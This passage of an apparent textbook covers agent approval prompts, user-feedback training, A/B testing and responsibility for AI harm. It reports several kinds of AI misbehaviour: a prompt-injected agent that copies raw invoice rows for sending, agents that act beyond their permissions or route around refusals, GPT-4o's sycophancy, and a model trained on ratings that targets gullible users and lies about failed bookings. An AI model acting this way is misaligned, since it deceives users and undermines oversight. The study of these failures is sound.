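Software developers probably have the most experience with approval prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then ran a survey with 115 responses, 107 of which covered permissions. Of those 107 people, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

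These are volunteers' self-reports and may be flattering. 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, and a fair test has to include requests that people should refuse. Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) to support that change to its own coding agent. It reports that users approve 97% of prompts and that 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

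In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. But a permission limited to one kind of access can still cover more than the task needs. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed other projects too.

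Refusing can be just as ambiguous. Another interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A "Don't allow" button could let users choose between refusing one command and ruling out the whole approach.

In February 2026, Anthropic studied how supervision changes with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News puts the figure at over 40% for users with 750 sessions, and adds that interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users who stop approving each step but intervene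 when something looks unusual.

This may be a sensible way to supervise, but the figures don't show that it catches more mistakes. Longer turns give people more chances to interrupt. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the shift may come from people choosing settings they prefer. Interrupting also can't undo an email that the agent has already sent.

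### Steps that look harmless one at a time

A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Planted instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, it asks the user to approve sending report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so an approval prompt that describes only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

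Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, used cases like this to compare four approval screens. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
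|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen showed the user's instruction word for word, highlighted the relevant earlier steps, and included a plain-language note that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The person still had to judge whether that broke the instruction.

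Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging those facts better may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ranged from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. The analysis wasn't preregistered, and volunteers from social media may differ from people who review such requests at work.

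Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than most people would meet. If only 10 in 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, replacing the short description with the last screen would stop about three more unsafe actions. People would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend nearly five more hours deciding. As with friction in question answering, the fuller screen is probably worth using only where a mistake would be serious.

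The fuller screen also adds a risk, because people may rely on its summary even when the summary is false. Hossain and colleagues didn't test what happens in that case.

### Rules written in advance

Users could also settle some decisions before the agent starts. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US adults from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and banking. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had set, and the other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what anyone had asked for.

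One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 decided on only the ten actions that an automatic review referred to them, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group of 35 first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
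|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automatic review, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The rules gave the least protection, mainly because users rarely decided in advance what to allow. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which deferred the decision to a prompt, and they usually said yes when prompted. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

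Fatigue alone doesn't explain this, since people with rules saw fewer prompts than people who approved everything. People with rules may have felt that the rules already protected them, but the study can't establish the reason. The last column also doesn't compare the two groups on the same set of actions, because people with rules saw prompts only for actions they had set to "ask".

Approving an unrequested action may not be a failure. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and nearly everyone in every group approved it, presumably because it seemed useful. Without that call, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the groups still differ. Yan also found that people sometimes approved actions they had earlier said the agent should never take.

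The difference between rules and per-action approval remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between rules and automatic review did not. Some members of the rules group joined in a later round of recruitment, but the first, fully randomised round gave similar results. No real money or data was at stake, and real consequences might make people more careful.

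People in all three groups felt highly in control, so a product team can't treat that feeling as evidence that users are protected. More specific rules might work better. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals for the same recipient, a system could propose a rule for that recipient alone and ask the user to confirm it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or deadlines rather than a settled preference. The confirmation step is therefore important, and its wording needs to make clear which actions will no longer trigger a prompt.

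### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Approval gets harder when a website is designed to mislead. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 web tasks, each with a different dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked box or a confusingly worded question. Their 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, on the other eight. They supervised by watching a recording, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with the agent.

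According to the paper's text, supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks. But its results table shows that with supervision, people avoided the dark pattern more often in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. Each figure comes from only about 10 to 12 people, so small differences are weak evidence.

Operator itself also accounts for much of this success. When Tang and colleagues first tested it without supervisors, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Supervised runs of those 11 tasks succeeded at least 91% of the time. In the other five, people supervising Operator avoided the dark pattern 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Supervision seems to help on these harder tasks, although nearly half of the decisions still went wrong.

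Part of the gain came from people ending the task whenever the agent did something unexpected. They also noticed less of the page. One said of the products the agent hadn't picked, "I did not even see other ones", and 13 had to guess why the agent chose what it did. When people are asked to approve a single product, the agent has already narrowed the decision. Showing them the best three options before the agent picks one, as a participant suggested, would give them something to compare.

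### A hundred routine prompts or two that matter

In another invented example, the pharmacy chain has an agent tidy its supplier files. The job takes 100 reversible steps, such as moving and renaming files, and two irreversible ones, which are permanently deleting a folder and emailing a price list to a supplier. Suppose 5% of steps of either kind are mistakes. A reversible mistake costs £2 to undo, and an irreversible one costs the chain £2,000.

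| | A prompt at every step | Prompts only at the two irreversible steps |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent deciding | 102 × 5 s = 8.5 minutes | 2 × 60 s = 2 minutes |
| Mistakes caught at a prompt | 15% | 60% |
| Expected cost of reversible mistakes | 5 × 0.85 × £2 = £8.50 | 5 × £2 = £10 |
| Expected cost of irreversible mistakes | 0.1 × 0.85 × £2,000 = £170 | 0.1 × 0.40 × £2,000 = £80 |
| Total | £178.50 | £90 |

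The 100 routine prompts save £1.50 in mistakes. If they tire people into missing an irreversible mistake, they cost far more than they save. The two-prompt design is better once people catch about 16% of the mistakes at its two prompts, barely above the 15% in the other column.

Yan's results are a reason to test that assumption, because people who saw fewer prompts did not refuse more often. If people caught only 10% of mistakes at the two prompts, the total would be £190, and prompting at every step would cost slightly less. The team also has to identify irreversible steps correctly. If it mistook both for routine steps, nobody would see a prompt and the expected cost would rise to £210.

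The product team partly controls whether a step is reversible. If the app moves deleted folders to a bin for 30 days, a mistaken deletion costs only £2. Only the email then needs a prompt, and the expected cost falls to about £50. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, with an undo button afterwards. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether someone can undo an action and how.

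Some actions can't be made reversible. An app can hold an email for a minute before sending it, but it can't undo the disclosure once a supplier has read a price list. A bin also keeps data that a customer may have wanted the chain to erase. And reversible steps can prepare an irreversible one, as when the agent copied invoice rows into report.csv. The prompt before the email therefore needs to show the user what went into the attachment.

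### Controls beyond the prompt

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and identified six interface patterns that regulators could require:

- **Visible thoughts, plans and actions:** the user can follow what the agent is doing, although the reasoning on display may not match the process that produced the action.
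- **Transfer of control:** the user can stop the agent or take over, and the designers have to decide what happens to a half-finished step.
- **Watch mode:** on sensitive pages, such as a bank's website, the agent needs the user's direct supervision and collects less information.
- **Custom rules:** the user sets how the agent performs consequential actions and when it must ask.
- **Editable memory:** the user can find, correct and delete what the agent has stored about them.
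- **Visible sandbox:** the screen shows that the agent is working in an isolated environment and whether that isolation still holds.

Feng and colleagues didn't test whether any of these controls protects people. Yan and Tang and colleagues tested versions of custom rules and watching, and in both cases people who had the control still let many bad actions through. A law that only required a control to be present would therefore achieve little without a test of what users do with it.

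Feng and colleagues would first write rules for the patterns that companies have the least reason to adopt on their own. Many developers already display an agent's thoughts because this makes a product easier to use, but few tell users whether the agent's sandbox is still intact. Feng and colleagues also want rules for the popular patterns, because a company might otherwise remove one for convenience or under market pressure.

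### Who answers for the click

After an accident, the log will show that a person pressed "Allow". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, so she calls it the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

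One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut, but it had stuck open. The screen shown to the customer whose tablets went to her old flat was similarly misleading, and the chain would be treating her as a crumple zone if it answered her complaint by saying that she had tapped to approve.

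The four-screen experiment helps to distinguish how much responsibility users bear for approving a bad request. People who saw only a short description could not have known that the attachment broke the user's instruction, so it makes little sense to blame them for approving it. Those who approved it with the consequence written above the button had a fair chance to refuse, and they bear more of the responsibility. A person who misses one bad request after a hundred harmless ones falls in between, because the lapse is theirs but whoever decided to show a hundred prompts could have predicted it.

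Tang and colleagues describe a "responsibility vacuum", in which nobody has agreed beforehand who answers for an agent's unsafe actions, so the consequences fall on the users least able to manage them. They want rules that state in advance whether the developer, the company deploying the agent or both are liable.

Users who ask for fewer interruptions accept some risk, which is a serious reply to Elish. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, facing a three-hour deadline, generated code without reading any of it, then tested and shipped it. Another lets the agent run and hopes for the best. Both are professionals who know that agents make mistakes, and they benefit from the extra speed. Holding the product team responsible for everything that follows would encourage it to add more prompts that users don't read.

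That reply works well for a developer who turns off prompts in an isolated copy of her own project. It is weaker when a product shows so many prompts that turning them off is the only practical way to get work done. It doesn't apply to someone who never chose the quieter setting because the company made it the default. A user also can't accept risk on behalf of other people, such as the suppliers whose invoices the agent sends out. A product team can make such cases easier to judge by saving a copy of the approval screen with each click, so investigators can see what the person had a chance to know.

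## How clicks and A/B tests shape the next model

Labels, folds and approval prompts only change what people do with a model's output, but feedback buttons can change the model itself. If a company trains on what the buttons record, the placement of a thumbs-up button can raise or lower $b$, the share of bad outputs, for everyone who uses the next version. This is the slow loop in DECAI's feedback equation.

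### From a button to a new model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole route from user feedback to the next model at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about one reply in 1,000.

The researchers turned the logs into a data set of a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 if the reply got a heart or 0 if it didn't. Because hearts were rare, they raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% of the data. They then trained a small language model to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart. That prediction served as a reward signal, a score used in training to make some kinds of output more likely.

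Finally, a larger model wrote four replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training pushed the larger model towards the best one. Separate reward models, trained on the judgements of expert annotators, also scored the replies for helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. They compared the versions in an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and measures what those users do. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

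| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at about 280 extra hearts per million replies. According to the paper's introduction, the increase came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with the 16% loss in the table.

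Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The most heavily trained version therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Companion apps that plead with users to stay do the opposite, and a team that rewarded long conversations might well get that behaviour or worse. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations in the logs it studied lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. People who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages, so the messages may not have caused the extra length. But a reward model trained to predict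 length would score them highly either way.

### What a click leaves out

Suppose the pharmacy customer gives a thumbs-up to a reply that says ibuprofen is fine with her tablets. If her blood pressure rises over the following week, she is unlikely to scroll back and change her rating. The app could ask her a few days later whether the advice had worked out, but many people would ignore the question, and people who had stopped using the app might never see it.

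The button also doesn't collect ratings from other people the reply affects, such as the sister of a man who asks a chatbot which of them was right in a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports lasting effects of this kind even on the median user, although public concern has centred on severe cases such as delusions. Giving people a choice between neutral, challenging and sycophantic systems didn't reduce their preference for sycophancy, so a personality menu may not solve the problem.

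Click data can also misrepresent people who never click. In Meta's data set, a reply without a heart counted as a 0, even if the reader was happy with it. Ordinary thumbs ratings have a different problem, because the people who give them may not be typical readers. In an invented example, 10,000 people read a flattering reply, which irritates 8,000 of them and delights the other 2,000. If 0.1% of the irritated readers press thumbs-down and 2% of the delighted ones press thumbs-up, there are 8 thumbs-down and 40 thumbs-up. Approval in the log is therefore 83%, even though 80% of readers disliked the reply.

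Users can favour conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for Anthropic's Claude and found that users rated conversations with "disempowerment potential" more favourably than the average conversation. The term means roughly that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. Still, a company that trained on these ratings would reward some of the conversations it should worry about most.

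### When flattery wins

Developers usually combine several reward signals, so the effect of ratings depends on their weight. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weight $w$ on ratings and $1-w$ on the main reward, their totals are:

$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w = 0.8 - 0.4w$$

$$R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.5(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w$$

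The totals are equal when $0.3 = 0.8w$, or $w = 0.375$. At a weight of 0.3, the honest reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.62. At 0.4, the honest reply scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.66, so training would favour flattery even though the main reward still scores the honest reply higher by as much as before.

The threshold differs from one question to another. If the honest reply leads by $\Delta_m$ on the main reward and the flattering one leads by $\Delta_u$ on ratings, flattery wins once

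$$w > \frac{\Delta_m}{\Delta_m + \Delta_u}$$

Ratings do little harm when the question is simple arithmetic, because $\Delta_m$ is large. But if a user asks "Is my business plan any good?", the main reward may barely distinguish the two replies, and even a small weight on ratings is enough to change which one scores higher.

Changes that are safe separately can also cross the threshold together. If three changes each add 0.15 to the weight on ratings, the honest reply wins when a team tests them one at a time, but with all three, $w$ is 0.45 and the flattering reply wins.

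### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI describes a similar pattern in its best-known sycophancy failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples users reported at the time. When one person said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

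The update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI didn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

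The system prompt may also have contributed. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted a system prompt that told the model to "match the user's vibe". Georgetown Law quotes OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin as saying the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The reported instruction resembles those xAI later blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

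Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- **Offline tests**, which put fixed sets of prompts to the model, generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- **Expert testers** talked to the model themselves. Some thought it "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style, but sycophancy wasn't on the list of things to look for.
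- **A/B tests** gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and wrote a week later that "this was the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from two days of usage data and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced some of the effect. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, chief executive Sam Altman posted that the update was "100% rolled back for free users", with paid users to follow, Fortune reported.

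### What employees told The New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account of the decision in their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, and that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about research. By April 2025, according to the article, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

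The rest of the story comes largely from unnamed employees. Four said that one candidate, called HH internally, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team found that HH felt off. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

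These employees' account fits OpenAI's own but is more damaging. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, while the employees describe a discussion of that problem. Both statements may be literally true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. OpenAI also said that test users liked the model, but didn't mention that they came back more often.

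The accounts also differ on the rollback. OpenAI described the restored version, known internally as GG, as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among "the last couple of" updates that Altman called too sycophantic. They report that OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose the March update's gains in maths, science and coding.

They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of which have led to lawsuits over the product's design. HH was live for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of them. GG and other versions were in use for much longer, but a list of cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened without a chatbot.

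OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended measuring return visits on the grounds that they show ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". People often do return because it is useful, but a daily visit looks the same in the data whether it comes from a student checking homework or from someone who can't sleep without talking to the model.

### What became of the promises

OpenAI's first post about the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let more users test models before release, and offer a choice of personalities. In a longer post on 2 May, it added plans for sycophancy tests, an opt-in "alpha" phase, and notes on each update's known limitations. OpenAI also promised to block a release over a behavioural problem even when A/B tests looked good.

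OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) provides the clearest follow-up. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On its offline test, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

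Training against a sycophancy score can teach a model to score well without making it more honest, so the offline result may overstate the improvement. The A/B figures are better evidence because they come from real conversations, but OpenAI measured them itself and called them preliminary.

In later releases, OpenAI kept some of its other promises, at least in part. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. By late November, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, users could also choose a "candid", "quirky" or "friendly" personality. Before releasing GPT-5.5, the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Their feedback is useful, but this wasn't quite the open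 alpha test OpenAI had described, because selected partners may use a model differently from people who confide in it.

The promises to block releases and to value long-term satisfaction are much harder to check. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes, had not arranged independent verification, and had not disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide on releases. The scores published since then show results, but not how much ratings count in training or who can overrule a favourable A/B test result.

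The commercial pressure has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing four employees, that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 because the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

In December, Altman called a "code red" over competition from Google, according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey's (2025) Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. Citing the same newspaper, Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that he wanted "better use of user signals". Futurism infers that this means more sycophancy, but a company can also use such signals to find faults.

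In notes on the Journal's article, the blogger ziyunli quotes its account of how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. People involved in the training said that ChatGPT prompted users to choose between two replies millions of times a day, and that the model learned from their choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices were popular but hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. The account is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, but if it is right, side-by-side choices in the chat window shaped GPT-4o well before thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did.

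### What a week of A/B testing measures

Companies rarely publish their A/B tests. Meta is an exception, and Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how it tested successive models for the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each test typically gave 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the old one for seven days. Meta then compared two numbers:

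- **Breadth** is the average share of periods in the test, such as days, in which a user engaged at all.
- **Depth** is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once.

Seven of the eight models that Meta released after the launch raised both numbers, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

Depth can mislead if read alone. Suppose five people chat for 10 minutes and five for 30, so depth is 20 minutes. If a new model drives away the first five and the others still chat for 30 minutes, depth rises by half, though nobody chats for longer. Breadth should be reported too, because it would fall and reveal the problem. But neither number shows whether a habit is pleasant or one the user regrets.

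A seven-day test is also short. In the four-week warmth trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions had lost most of their early advantage in engagement by the end. A week-long test would have ended after five sessions, before the novelty wore off. It would probably have overstated the lasting appeal of warmth and missed most of the period in which attachment could grow.

A/B tests catch some failures that reward models miss. Meta's V12 model scored higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time on a reward model trained on user traffic, but did so only 43.7% of the time on a second reward model trained on internal conversations. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Training had exploited errors in the first reward model, and one symptom was a surge in emojis. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

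That safeguard protects engagement, because the test measures engagement. A model that became more engaging by flattering people would count as a success under the same process.

### When only a few users are easy to manipulate

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the whole loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had other models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and rate its replies. They retrained it on the ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations.

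The model learned to do whatever earned good ratings. When simulated users said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence and rated encouragement highly, the model encouraged them. In another setting, where a booking tool failed and users couldn't see the error, the model began telling them that their booking had succeeded.

The researchers then ran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and behaved well with everyone else. It could still recognise them when that information didn't describe them as gullible. A real chatbot can get similar information from a memory profile.

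Two common remedies did little or caused new problems. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. In the booking setting, using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant started talking people out of their trips instead, which a filter is less likely to detect.

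Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real users and that one of their other settings was unrealistic. Their result depends on how plausible it is that a few real people reward harmful replies, and the Claude ratings suggest that some do. Meta's experiment with hearts later confirmed the general mechanism in a live product, though the behaviour it produced was annoying rather than dangerous. Han and colleagues didn't test whether their model treated vulnerable people differently.

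Targeting of this kind would be very hard to detect in an A/B test. Ratings from 2% of users would rise, ratings from the other 98% would stay the same, and the average would rise slightly.

### Why a clean test can miss rare harm

Suppose a harmful reply occurs in a share $p$ of conversations, and testers examine $n$ independent ones. The chance that they find none is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result satisfies:

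$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean conversations, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful conversations is therefore 0.1%. At that rate, 100,000 of every 100 million conversations would be harmful. The true number may be zero, but the test can't rule out 100,000. Testers would need three million clean conversations to lower the bound to one in a million.

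The bound is optimistic in practice. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful conversations, it doubles to $6/n$. If 300 people supplied ten conversations each, the sample may be little more informative than 300 independent conversations, because someone prone to delusions is prone to them in all ten. If testers ask short, clear questions during office hours, the bound doesn't apply to long conversations late at night.

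Finding a few cases isn't enough either, because some people will be in crisis whichever model they use. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new model raised that to 0.10%, a test with 10,000 users on each version would find about 7 cases with the old model and 10 with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100,000 users on each, the counts would be about 70 and 100, and chance probably wouldn't explain the difference.

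OpenAI missed the flattery in April 2025 because it had no measure of sycophancy and discounted the people who had noticed it. The flattery was common enough for users to notice within two days, so even a modest test would have contained plenty of examples. The $3/n$ bound matters instead for rarer and more serious effects, such as encouraging a delusion. Detecting these required a larger test as well as the right measure, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

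### Slower releases and longer tests

In a staged release, a team gives a new model to a small share of users, checks for problems, and then expands access. Suppose a model does serious harm in one conversation in 10,000. Over 100 million conversations, a full release would cause about 10,000 cases, while a first stage covering 1% of those conversations would cause about 100. Even if monitoring caught only a fifth of those 100, the team would have about 20 cases to read before the other 99% of conversations took place.

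A staged rollout works only if each stage lasts long enough and somebody looks for the right problems. OpenAI tested its April update on a small group first, but it relied on ratings and usage, and it released the update to everyone within about two days. A team could also keep a random 1% of users on the old model for some months and compare them with users of the new one. This would help reveal slow effects such as growing dependence, but the users on the old model would wait longer for improvements, including safety fixes.

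Testers use long conversations to find harm that a random sample would rarely include. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5.1 system card that its offline tests are typically very long and include bad replies from earlier models in the previous turns, so the new model has to recover from a conversation that has already gone wrong. Such tests can reveal a weakness before release, but they can't measure how often it will matter, because the testers chose the conversations. Monitoring real traffic provides that estimate, with some loss of privacy and many false alarms when the harm is rare.

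Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford laboratory that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was much better at recognising mental health problems but couldn't detect harmful patterns across long conversations. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

### What ratings catch

Companies still have reason to pay attention to their users. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary people's priorities. Annotators' judgements are also hard to learn from. Meta's best reward model for its characters agreed with annotators on only 65% of comparisons from live chats, where guessing would give 50%.

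Some faults are easy to overlook from inside a company. Nie and colleagues found in user traffic that their model often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. The reward model, trained on annotators' preferences, contributed to the problem by favouring English replies. After the team collected examples of the failure and corrected that bias, the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. Over the whole project, unnecessary refusals on user traffic also fell from more than 20% to under 5%. The team found such faults by studying real conversations, and would have learned much less from counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

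Ratings can also predict how people will react to a model. Across ten earlier versions of Meta AI, the reward model's predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts users gave. The prediction is therefore useful for spotting a version that people will dislike, but it is less reliable once developers train a model to maximise it, as the goodbyes showed.

One way to keep ratings in training is to count them only for replies that meet a minimum score on the main reward. Han and colleagues suggest this for hearts, but they didn't test it. In the earlier example, a minimum of 0.7 would exclude the flattering reply, which scores 0.5, however much weight ratings had. This depends on the main reward being accurate, because the flattering reply would still pass if it were given 0.75.

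Ratings may be most useful when a person reads the conversations behind them. If 40 customers of the pharmacy app press thumbs-down on replies about the same tablet, a pharmacist who reads those conversations might discover that the leaflet in the database is out of date, which retraining the model on the 40 clicks would not fix.

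## Whether product engineers share responsibility for the effects

If the pharmacist traces those 40 complaints to an out-of-date leaflet, somebody can replace it the same afternoon. Working out who was responsible for the bad answers is harder, partly because the word "responsible" has at least four senses:

| Sense | What it asks | In the pharmacy app |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Whose act or omission contributed to the harm? | The engineer whose code attached the old leaflet to each prompt |
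| Role duty | Whose job is it to prevent or repair the harm? | Whoever looks after the leaflet database, even if they started last week |
| Blame | Who deserves criticism? | A manager who ignored two earlier complaints |
| Legal liability | Whom can a court order to pay? | Probably the pharmacy chain |

These can fall on four different people. The engineer contributed to the harm, but he did nothing wrong if he had no reason to doubt the leaflet. The new database manager has a duty to fix a problem she didn't cause. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* examined such questions in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which updates the essay, notes that people's position in a hierarchy or ability to pay may make them answerable for harm they didn't directly cause.

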